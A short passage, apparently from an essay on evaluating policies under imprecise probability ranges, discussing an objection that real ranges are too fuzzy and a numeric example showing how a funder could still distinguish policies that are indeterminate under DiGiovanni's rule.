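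One judge thought the boundaries of real ranges were too fuzzy for this to work. In the example, changing the unlisted effect's range to between −14 and +8 lowers the score from 0.2 to about −0.09. But a funder could still use the measure to separate a policy that nearly every reasonable estimate favours from one on which the estimates are evenly split, even though both are indeterminate under DiGiovanni's rule.
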